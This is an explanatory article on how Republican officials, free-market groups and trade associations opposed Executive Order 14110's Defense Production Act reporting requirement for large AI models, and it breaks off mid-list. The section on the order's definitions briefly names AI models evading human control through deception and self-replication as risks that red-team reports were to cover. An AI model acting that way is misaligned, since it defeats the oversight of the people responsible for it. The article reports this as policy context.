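# Republican and industry opposition to AI reporting under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2024

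## What did the 2023 order make AI developers report, and under what law?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging set of instructions to federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the order concerned what the agencies should do, but Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest AI models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the legal authority for this requirement. The 1950 law lets the president direct, fund and survey private industry for national defense.

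Over the following year, Republican officials, free-market groups, trade associations and venture investors objected to the reporting requirement. They argued that the president had stretched a defense production law to regulate a civilian technology, and the reports would burden startups, as well as developers who release their models for anyone to download. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

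### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does policy research for Congress. Four of the law's original seven titles let the government requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Congress let those four expire in 1953 and kept only Titles I, III and VII, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group.

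Title I of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as amended, lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. He may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the act to prioritize vaccine-related contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

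Title III authorizes the president to use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to support companies that can expand the domestic supply of goods essential to national defense. The president must normally first determine that industry would not supply the item in time without help. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration announced $42 million in DPA money for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

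Title VII contains the act's definitions and other provisions, including rules for voluntary agreements with industry and for the review of foreign takeovers. Its definition of "national defense" is broader than the everyday meaning and covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity".

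Biden's order cited the DPA as a whole for its AI reporting requirement, without naming a section. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that was to collect the reports, later cited Section 705, in Title VII, as its authority. The requirement involved no priority contracts or subsidies.

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. When Biden signed the order, the expiry date was 30 September 2025. The law lapsed on that date and remained lapsed until November 2025, when Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Congressional Research Service analysts. A defense bill in December 2025 moved the date to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of a stopgap spending bill, then changed the date to 11 December 2026. The president signed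 the stopgap on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

### Section 705

Section 705 lets the president, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He may use these powers on any person, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the DPA. This expressly includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

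BIS already used Section 705 for its industrial base surveys, mandatory questionnaires it uses to study an industry's capacity to support national defense. Most cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and BIS conducts them at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department or NASA. The bureau described this practice in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed to collect the AI reports through the same program.

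Congress required the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Willfully failing to comply with Section 705, or with a rule under it, is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If someone defies a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company able to train a model of the size at issue here, so the threat lay in the criminal conviction and possible prison term. A bill to renew the DPA, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

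If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it submitted unless the president determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same $10,000 fine and year in prison.

The president holds the Section 705 power while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, a lapse like the one in 2025 would not by itself have ended a reporting duty based on Section 705.

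### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to begin requiring reports. The main duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model".

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through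 deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

A company within the definition had to report on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned work on training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owns and who possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model;
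- how the model performed in red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or unintended things, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The order tied the red-teaming reports to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four risks: making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, discovering software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

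This interim wording did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had done no red-teaming on biological weapons had no such results to report. The wording for the period after NIST finished its guidance is less clear. It called for a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on that guidance but did not specify whether a company had to do the testing.

The order also required reports on computing hardware. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company could therefore have had to report its data centers even if it trained no models of its own.

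### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) required the secretary of commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to be subject to the reporting requirements, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary issued a definition, the order's own size thresholds applied.

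The compute threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, meaning the elementary calculations performed to train the model. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, it was 10^23, a thousandth of that.

A computing cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data center, were connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster running at exactly that rate would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. An actual training run would take longer, because clusters do not sustain their theoretical maximum.

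### What the order did not do

Section 4.2(a) required only disclosure. Developers did not need a license or the Commerce Department's approval to train or release a model, and the department gained no power to stop a release because of the test results. The section also set no safety standard for models. A company could have reported alarming red-team results, released the model the next day and still have complied with the reporting requirement.

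Most of the order's other provisions did not rely on the DPA. They directed federal agencies to do work that might later affect companies. NIST was to write guidelines for secure AI development, the Energy Department was to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and other threats from AI, and the Treasury was to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity at banks.

The DPA was the legal basis for only part of Section 4.2. Subsections (c) and (d) called for regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. Biden based these measures on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks first declared in 2015, whereas the reporting duty on American developers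 invoked no emergency. The two sets of reports are easy to confuse because the interim threshold for the foreign customers' models was also 10^26 operations.

### The first demands, January 2024

BIS put the duty into effect on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

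Some companies answered this survey. In September 2024 BIS wrote that it had "collected information responsive to the requirements" of Section 4.2(a) through it, and it made allowance for companies that had already submitted complete information. BIS did not name the companies, say how many there were or describe their answers, which its regulations treat as confidential, so it is unclear how much the government learned. BIS also judged that month that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the answers probably concerned plans, security measures and smaller models more than finished models above the threshold.

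### The proposed rule, September 2024

The order called for ongoing reports, but the January survey was a one-time exercise. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the survey a standing obligation by adding Section 702.7 to its regulations on industrial base surveys.

The rule would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", meaning any American citizen or permanent resident, any organization formed under American law (including its foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. BIS noted that its definition of a company could include universities and research centers. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would meet the thresholds, and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying.

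Anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a qualifying cluster, or planning to do either within six months, would have had to email a notification to BIS by the next quarterly date (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October). BIS would then have sent detailed questions and allowed 30 calendar days for answers.

A developer that decided in March to start a qualifying run in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notice had to cover everything planned up to 15 October. If BIS's questions had arrived on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May. If BIS had found them incomplete, the developer would have had 14 days to resubmit. It would have had seven days to answer any further clarifying questions, though it could have asked for more time. The run could have gone ahead throughout, because the rule contained no waiting period. Once the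 developer had nothing more to report, it would still have had to confirm this to BIS each quarter for seven consecutive quarters.

The questions had to address the three subjects in the order: training activities, model weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS explained that Section 4.2(a)(i) mandates all four, but the order lists only the first three. The proposed regulation also provided that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a company could tell from the rule when it would have to report but not everything it would be asked.

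BIS kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models, at 10^23, to a separate survey. It also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some systems, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so linked machines at several sites could count as one cluster. BIS also told owners to calculate the 10^20 figure "without sparsity", meaning without credit for a hardware technique that skips zeros and so raises a chip's nominal speed.

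The bureau gave the public 30 days to comment, until 11 October 2024. Thirty days is the minimum the DPA normally allows for a regulation. The bureau asked in particular whether quarterly was the right interval for notices, whether the thresholds were sound, and how it should collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive".

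## What did Republican officials do to stop the requirement?

Republican officials opposed the reporting requirement through hearings, public statements and a letter to the Commerce Department, none of which could suspend it. With Biden in office, suspending it would have taken an act of Congress or a court ruling. Neither came before Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so BIS could go ahead with its survey and proposed rule in the meantime.

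### First reactions in the House

Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, criticized the order about two weeks after Biden signed it. She objected to its "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on AI developers, according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden’s AI executive order*.

Nancy Mace of South Carolina was milder at first. On 6 December 2023, she held a hearing on the order as chair of the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and government technology. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), Mace noted that Biden had invoked "extraordinary emergency powers" under the DPA. But she said most of the order told agencies to guard against specific high-risk uses of AI and did not regulate the technology itself, which she called "a critical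 distinction". She did not claim in her opening statement that the reporting requirement was illegal.

Republicans had invited four of the five witnesses, and one of the four praised the requirement. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, said he was "particularly impressed" by the order's focus on dual-use foundation models. He called the duties it imposed "basic disclosures" and "minimal safety testing". His main worry was that other parts of the order would slow the government's adoption of AI.

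Two more of the Republicans' witnesses did not object to reporting in principle. Kate Goodloe of BSA, a trade association for software companies, said the effects of the new duties would depend on how the administration carried them out, and urged it to consult industry. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, opposed any licensing of general-purpose models but wanted Congress to also require companies to report harms their AI systems had caused. He said Mace herself had called for this kind of information.

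McMorris Rodgers addressed the DPA directly a week later, on 13 December, when her full committee questioned officials from the Energy, Commerce and Health departments. The Republican staff memo for the hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects including data privacy, robocalls and the power grid.

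Axios reported that McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the act inconsistent, because he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. She also said the provision was very broad and "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the department did not see it as an approval process and that it was "really just an information gathering exercise".

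Khan's description matched the order, which gave Commerce no power to approve or reject a model. McMorris Rodgers had a stronger case if she meant that reporting might later lead to licensing, but that was a prediction. Her complaint about semiconductors was hard to reconcile with the argument that Biden had stretched the act, since it implied he should have used it more widely.

### Plans in the Senate

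Mike Rounds of South Dakota was among the first Republican senators to object publicly. In December 2023, after a Senate forum on AI and national security, he told reporters that his party did not doubt Biden's intentions but would prefer to act through legislation. In January he was blunter, telling Politico "There's not a national emergency" on AI (Chatterjee and Bordelon, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, 2024). Rounds was then drafting AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, so he objected to the president's use of this law, not to federal AI rules in general.

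Staff for Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Chatterjee and Bordelon that his office was exploring changes to the DPA as a way to weaken the order. John Thune, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he was working with Cruz and others to limit the DPA's use for new AI testing and training rules.

Republican staff on Cruz's committee were also reportedly slowing all AI regulation that came before it. This weakened the party's argument that Congress should make such decisions, because Democrats could reply that Republicans were helping to keep Congress from making any.

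Politico published its report on 26 January 2024, the day BIS put the requirement into effect. A Commerce spokesperson defended the requirement in almost the same words as Khan had, calling it an "information-gathering exercise" that covered a limited set of advanced models. Most Democrats in Congress supported the administration, although one Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said officials should not use the DPA "in a heavy-handed fashion".

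### The attorneys general's letter

In February 2024, 20 Republican state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The group included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Virginia. They were responding to a request for information from NIST, the agency responsible for the order's testing guidance.

According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, the officials argued that the DPA lets the president order the production of materials for military defense but does not let him supervise the development of a new technology. They wrote that any regulation of AI should come through the constitutional process and "not by executive fiat". They said they shared the goal of safe AI and asked the administration to work with Congress and the states.

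Fox News published longer extracts, in which the attorneys general wrote that the order gave the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function" and forced developers into an "opaque and undemocratic process". They expected this to discourage AI development, entrench the largest technology companies and do little to protect citizens. They also called the reporting requirement "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing AI models and pressing them to shape the models to the administration's liking. They warned NIST not to use its role to promote censorship.

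The accusation of pretext concerned officials' intentions. BIS had sent its first survey only weeks earlier, and the attorneys general were predicting what the government would do, not describing anything it had done. Their complaint that the administration had created a "governmental black box" had more substance, because Section 4.2 detailed what companies had to report but gave little indication of how officials would use the information.

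The letter was a response to a request for information, so it did not oblige NIST to change course, and a different agency, BIS, ran the survey. Reyes promised that the states would "remain vigilant" as the administration carried out the order, but he did not announce a lawsuit. The attorneys general also put questions to the Commerce Department. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress on 21 March that he had not seen any answers.

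The letter gave Republicans in Congress a source to cite. Mace relied on it in March, when she took a much harsher view of the requirement than she had before.

### The hearing on renewing the DPA

Any change to the DPA itself would normally go through the House Financial Services Committee, which has jurisdiction over the law. One of its subcommittees met on 12 March 2024 to discuss the renewal due by September 2025. The subcommittee's chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri, said the committee had not held a general hearing on the act since May 2013.

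AI reporting received little attention in the House Financial Services Committee transcript, *Mission Critical* (2024). Luetkemeyer listed recent uses of the act by Trump and Biden and called the AI requirement one of the more controversial. Only one member, Young Kim of California, asked about it, wanting to know whether any administration had used Title VII this way before, and how often.

Luke Nicastro, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, answered that the Commerce Department had historically used Title VII to assess the industrial base and, to his knowledge, had never applied those powers to AI. He said this raised the question of which areas Congress considered appropriate, but did not say whether the requirement was lawful.

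Jeffrey Nadaner, a former Pentagon official, criticized surveys as "a very old way of doing things" and said that companies could now look up supply-chain information almost instantly in commercial software. Such software might have helped BIS find out who supplied AI hardware, but it would not have included unpublished red-team results or companies' planned training runs.

Most of the hearing concerned shipyards, munitions, critical minerals and competition with China. Nadaner and Roger Zakheim of the Ronald Reagan Institute both wanted Congress to focus the act more on military needs, and Zakheim favored returning to the original 1950 definition of national defense. A narrower definition could have weakened the legal basis for AI reporting, but neither man proposed it for that purpose.

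The hearing also showed why opponents could not easily let the act expire. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at Americans for Prosperity, a group in the conservative Koch network, had told Politico that Congress should let the act lapse unless members agreed to significant reform. Nicastro said the Defense Department placed an average of 300,000 to 350,000 priority orders through the act's Title I system and had at least 56 active projects under Title III. A lapse would have disrupted these orders and projects, while the Section 705 power behind the AI reports would have stayed in force for two more years.

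The subcommittee held a second hearing on 8 May. Republicans asked about using the act to compete with China, and members of both parties asked about strengthening the defense industrial base, according to *Mission Critical* (2024), a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA.

### "White House Overreach on AI"

Mace used her second hearing, on 21 March 2024, to attack the requirement directly. Republicans invited three critics from free-market groups: Thierer, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Democrats invited Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution. No Commerce Department official testified.

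Mace said at the hearing that Biden's use of the DPA appeared to be "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" (House Oversight Committee transcript, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She had been more careful in her prepared remarks, where she attributed to the attorneys general the claim that the requirement lacked legal authority (committee release, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

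Mace argued that the act's powers were meant for war or a national emergency. She said that the country was not at war and that, because AI was not going away, powers based on an AI emergency would have no natural end. She also feared that the requirement would deter new developers, help China catch up and expose sensitive data to hackers. The three critics agreed that Biden had used a law meant to increase production to regulate an industry.

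Some claims made at the hearing were inaccurate. Mace said companies would have to share their most valuable secrets "on a daily basis", but even BIS's later proposal called only for quarterly notices. Huddleston said developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming", although Section 4.2 required only test results.

Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Thierer said he was not aware of any such use. Chilson said he had heard of a request based on Biden's order but knew of no earlier case. The government had used the DPA this way for its industrial base surveys, which Nicastro had described to the Financial Services subcommittee nine days earlier.

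The panel also knew little about what BIS was doing. When Mace asked about progress on the DPA provisions, Chilson said he had only heard that some companies received a request in mid-December, more than a month before the date BIS gives for its survey. The request puzzled him because he understood that no existing model met the threshold, but he acknowledged that the order also covered companies planning such models.

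William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether a chief executive or board member could go to jail if a company failed to report. Turner Lee agreed that enforcement needed more clarification, and Thierer said he had no answer. Section 705 allows prison terms, but nobody at the hearing could say whom prosecutors would charge.

### The Democrats' answer

Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that Biden had acted because Congress would not. Chilson had counted 28 AI bills under consideration, but Connolly replied that none had become law and none was likely to in that Congress. "This is not a serious Congress," he said, a remark The Washington Times (2024) also reported. Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts called the charge of overreach "absurd" and pointed to testimony on how AI was harming women's and girls' privacy and civil rights.

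Turner Lee described the order as preparation for a more responsible AI industry. She noted that the administration had built it on earlier work, including voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. She said clear expectations would give companies more certainty and so help them innovate. She reminded members that the DPA provisions were only a small part of the order.

These arguments defended the policy better than they defended its legality. Turner Lee said that the administration had invoked the DPA "in absence of congressional action", but neither she nor the Democratic members identified a provision of the act that authorized the reports. They could have cited Section 705 and BIS's existing surveys. Timmons answered that a slow Congress did not give the president a right to legislate, though he conceded that lawmakers should "get our act together".

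Connolly had a point that the Republicans' own witnesses were divided. He reminded the subcommittee that people Republicans had invited in December had praised the order, and he read out three quotations as coming from different witnesses. Two were from Ho and one was from Goodloe, and all three were about the order in general or NIST's voluntary risk framework. He overlooked Hammond, whose praise for the focus on dual-use models and the disclosure duties was more relevant.

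The critics did not reject the whole order. Mace said she was glad it would strengthen the government's AI workforce and make it easier for agencies to contract with private AI companies. In his written testimony, Chilson (2024) accepted that the president had authority for many of the actions in the order, and called some of them advisable. He thought the order was strongest where it dealt with the government's own use of AI. Thierer also called some of its provisions "more reasonable".

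The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024), the Republican majority's summary of the hearing, left out these concessions and listed the critics' arguments under the heading that the requirements would stifle American innovation. The subcommittee could publicize these objections, but it had no jurisdiction to amend the DPA.

### Obernolte questions Raimondo

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the legal question with Raimondo on 26 June 2024, when she testified about her department's budget before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. Hill Heat's *The Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Commerce Budget* (2024) lists AI as another topic of the hearing.

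Obernolte told her that Congress had intended the DPA to secure munitions supplies in wartime. He said that the United States had declared no wars and that the companies that would have to report had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. He asked how the act could be an appropriate authority for the requirement.

Raimondo told Rep. Obernolte, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles," but said that the relevant modern technology included AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones. The exchange appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, which opposed the requirement, summarized the rest of her answer. By its account, she suggested that Commerce was using the DPA because Congress had not provided new tools, and she asked for more tools for BIS.

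Obernolte described the law too narrowly, since the act's definition of national defense covers much more than war and munitions. Raimondo reasonably answered the claim that AI companies had nothing to do with defense. But a technology's importance to national defense does not by itself give the president power to demand reports about it, and the foundation's quotation from her reply does not mention Section 705. BIS cited that section less than three months later, when it proposed the permanent rule.

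### Legislation and spending

Republicans would have needed Democratic support to carry out the plans that Cruz and Thune described in January 2024, because Democrats controlled the Senate and Biden could veto a bill that took the power away from him. The renewal of the DPA gave Republicans some leverage, because the Defense Department depended on the act and Congress would be under pressure to pass something. Chatterjee and Bordelon reported that it was unclear whether Congress would reform the law before the renewal deadline. Trump rescinded the order eight months before that deadline.

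House Republicans also had influence over the department's budget. While Raimondo was testifying in June, a House Appropriations panel was working on a bill that would have given BIS $36.7 million less than the president requested, according to WTTL's *Raimondo Defends Commerce Budget on the Hill*. Raimondo warned that the proposed cuts to her department would undermine its efforts to stop China from illegally obtaining American technology.

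Such a cut would have left BIS with less money for all its work, including the export controls that many Republicans supported, and the bureau could still have chosen to continue the AI survey. To stop the survey, Congress would have needed a spending rider, a clause that forbids an agency from using its funds for a particular purpose.

### The threat of a lawsuit

From the beginning, opponents talked about going to court. Carl Szabo, general counsel of the technology trade association NetChoice, told Politico in January 2024 that the requirement was "a clear violation of executive authority". He expected "a swift rebuke from the courts" once someone challenged it. Other technology lobbyists indicated they might sue once the Commerce Department began using its new authority, which it did that same day.

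By then, Americans for Prosperity had sued the department and NIST in federal district court for documents about the DPA and AI, which it had sought in two Freedom of Information Act requests. A victory would have given the group information about how officials had planned the requirement, but companies would still have had to report.

When Szabo made this prediction, the Supreme Court was considering a case about fishing rules that threatened the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the case's impact on the order was "potentially huge." The court overturned the doctrine in June 2024, so a judge hearing a challenge after that would not have had to accept the Commerce Department's interpretation of the DPA.

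A legal challenge to the requirement would have needed a suitable plaintiff. Federal courts generally hear a case only if the plaintiff has been harmed or soon will be, and a trade association must usually show that at least one of its members meets that test. Few companies were large enough to be covered, and several of the likely candidates, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They may have seen little reason to sue over information that the law required the government to keep confidential.

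Timing also made a court challenge difficult. In March 2024, Chilson was still speaking of a "judicial course correction" as a future possibility. BIS did not propose its permanent rule until September, and courts normally wait for an agency to finish a rule before they review it. Trump rescinded the order four months later, before BIS had finished the rule.

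## Who campaigned against it outside government?

Free-market advocacy groups, trade associations and venture investors criticized the reporting requirement, but they wanted different things. The advocacy groups argued that Biden had misused the DPA and wanted the government to drop the requirement. Three large trade associations that commented on BIS's proposed rule accepted that companies would have to report, but asked for fewer reports and better protection of the data. The investors opposed many kinds of AI regulation, and the reporting requirement was a small part of their political campaign.

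### Americans for Prosperity Foundation

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation campaigned against the requirement for almost a year. Chatterjee and Bordelon reported that the nonprofit is affiliated with Americans for Prosperity, which the Koch brothers founded, and that another group with Koch ties had driven the fishing case that threatened the Chevron doctrine.

On 14 November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed the order, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sent Freedom of Information Act requests to the Commerce Department and NIST. The requests were part of its Emergency Powers Reform Project, which uses government records to publicize what the foundation considers abuses of presidential power. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst there, said that treating AI as an emergency "fabricates a never-ending crisis" and that any regulation should come from Congress (Americans for Prosperity's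 *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023)).

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) said in a later court complaint that it had asked Commerce for records showing what law authorized the reports, and for emails from Raimondo and four other named officials. It gave the department keywords to narrow the search, including "4555", the number of Section 705 in the U.S. Code. The foundation had correctly guessed the legal basis ten months before BIS published its proposed rule.

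Other keywords concerned people who might have influenced the order, including Barack Obama, Bruce Reed (Biden's deputy chief of staff), and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. Reed was in charge of developing the administration's AI strategy and had hosted Harris and two colleagues at the White House that spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*.

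Commerce declined to search the emails of officials whom the foundation had described only as responsible for the AI reports, saying it needed a name or job title. Neither agency had produced any records by the December deadlines that the foundation calculated. The foundation sued on 10 January 2024 and announced the lawsuit on 26 January. Americans for Prosperity complained in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) that the order seemed to cover even developers without government contracts.

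Kimbrell and his colleague James Czerniawski made a broader case in *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion article in The Hill. They compared the AI requirement to Biden's use of the DPA in May 2022, when he gave makers of baby formula priority in buying ingredients. They blamed the formula shortage on federal regulation and predicted that Biden's AI rules would hold back American developers in the same way. The comparison was weak because Section 4.2 required only disclosure.

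They also pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled against Biden's use of emergency powers to forgive student loans and to impose a vaccine-or-test mandate on large employers. Those rulings supported their claim that the administration had overreached before, but had little bearing on the DPA because the policies rested on other laws.

In March 2024 the foundation turned to Congress. Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, wrote to Luetkemeyer on the day of his subcommittee's hearing on renewing the act. They asked Congress to:

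- tighten the act's definitions so that presidents could use it only for defense;
- make presidential determinations under the act expire after 30 days unless Congress approved them, and every six months after that unless Congress approved them again;
- require agencies to publish what they do under the act, for example on dedicated websites;
- require each agency's inspector general to review its use of the act every year;
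- stop presidents from waiving the duty to notify Congress.

Otherwise, they wrote, Congress should consider letting the act lapse. Narrower definitions would have threatened the AI reports most, while the time limits might not have affected them. Presidents make formal determinations to use some of the act's other powers, such as Title III funding, but Section 705 does not require one.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) took its last major step on 7 October 2024, when it asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule. It objected to the rule's legal basis, arguing that AI was not an emergency. It also said the reporting would be indefinite and burdensome, and would put companies' proprietary information at risk. Kimbrell wanted the government and companies to cooperate voluntarily instead.

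### Other free-market groups

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and less government spending, called the requirement "clearly an overreach" and a "backdoor licensing regime" in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. The group wanted Congress to define the act's uses more narrowly and to approve any new interpretation of its powers. For uses not directly related to defense, it suggested a time limit or a further vote of Congress.

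The National Taxpayers Union (NTU) had a reasonable concern about precedent, although the reporting requirement was not a form of licensing. NTU argued that companies might hesitate to build factories in the United States if a president could use the Defense Production Act for any industry with some connection to national defense.

NTU also doubted that AI had much to do with national defense, or that even the most advanced models could help with biological weapons or hacking. As evidence of how limited AI was, it cited a $5 million prize for a model that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. The prize was poor evidence even at the time, because a model could be useful to a hacker without being good at competition mathematics.

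Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also made the legal objection, telling Chatterjee and Bordelon that the act "is about production — it has it in the title — and not restriction".

These groups promoted each other's work. In a newsletter for Americans for Prosperity (2024), Czerniawski quoted Thierer and Neil Chilson and called the Abundance Institute "our friends". He also quoted Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future, who warned of "well-funded extremists" seeking control over AI. Thierer, Chilson and Cato's Jennifer Huddleston were the three critics at Mace's March hearing.

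Biden's order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, to study open-weight models, which anyone can download. In its comment to NTIA, the Abundance Institute (2024) questioned whether the agency could draw clear lines between "amorphous concepts" such as open and closed models. NTIA's study concerned possible future policy and did not rely on the DPA.

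### Trade associations

NetChoice was the trade association most openly hostile to the requirement. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, predicted in January 2024 that the courts would strike it down. In April he also opposed a separate proposal that would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

In *Comment of NetChoice*, Szabo (2024) wrote that this proposal would chill research and investment, and that the country did not need an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. He wanted cloud providers to report known or suspected malicious activity, whether or not it involved AI. To support his case, he twice cited a 2018 article by Thierer and Huddleston.

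The cloud proposal did not rely on the DPA, so NetChoice had two separate objections. It thought Biden had used the wrong law to require the domestic reports, and it opposed reporting rules triggered by a model's size, regardless of which law authorized them.

Three other associations took a much milder position in their comments on BIS's proposed rule, which they filed on the deadline, 11 October 2024. They were the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby. None argued that BIS lacked authority under the DPA or asked it to withdraw the rule.

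*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) began by supporting BIS's efforts to ensure that dual-use foundation models are safe and reliable. SIIA (2024) supported the order's overall vision and acknowledged the role Biden had given BIS under the DPA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did not discuss the legal basis.

The trade groups objected mainly to quarterly reporting. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions, double the 30 days BIS had proposed.

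All three thought BIS had underestimated the work involved. BIS's estimate worked out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. The Chamber said a company would have to gather information from its computing, modeling, red-teaming, sales forecasting and legal teams. None of the three offered its own estimate.

The associations also asked BIS to:

- state whether a company had to keep sending detailed reports on a cluster it had already reported and was still using;
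- make clear whether the reports would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests;
- use a safer method than email for submissions, which CCIA and SIIA both considered inadequate;
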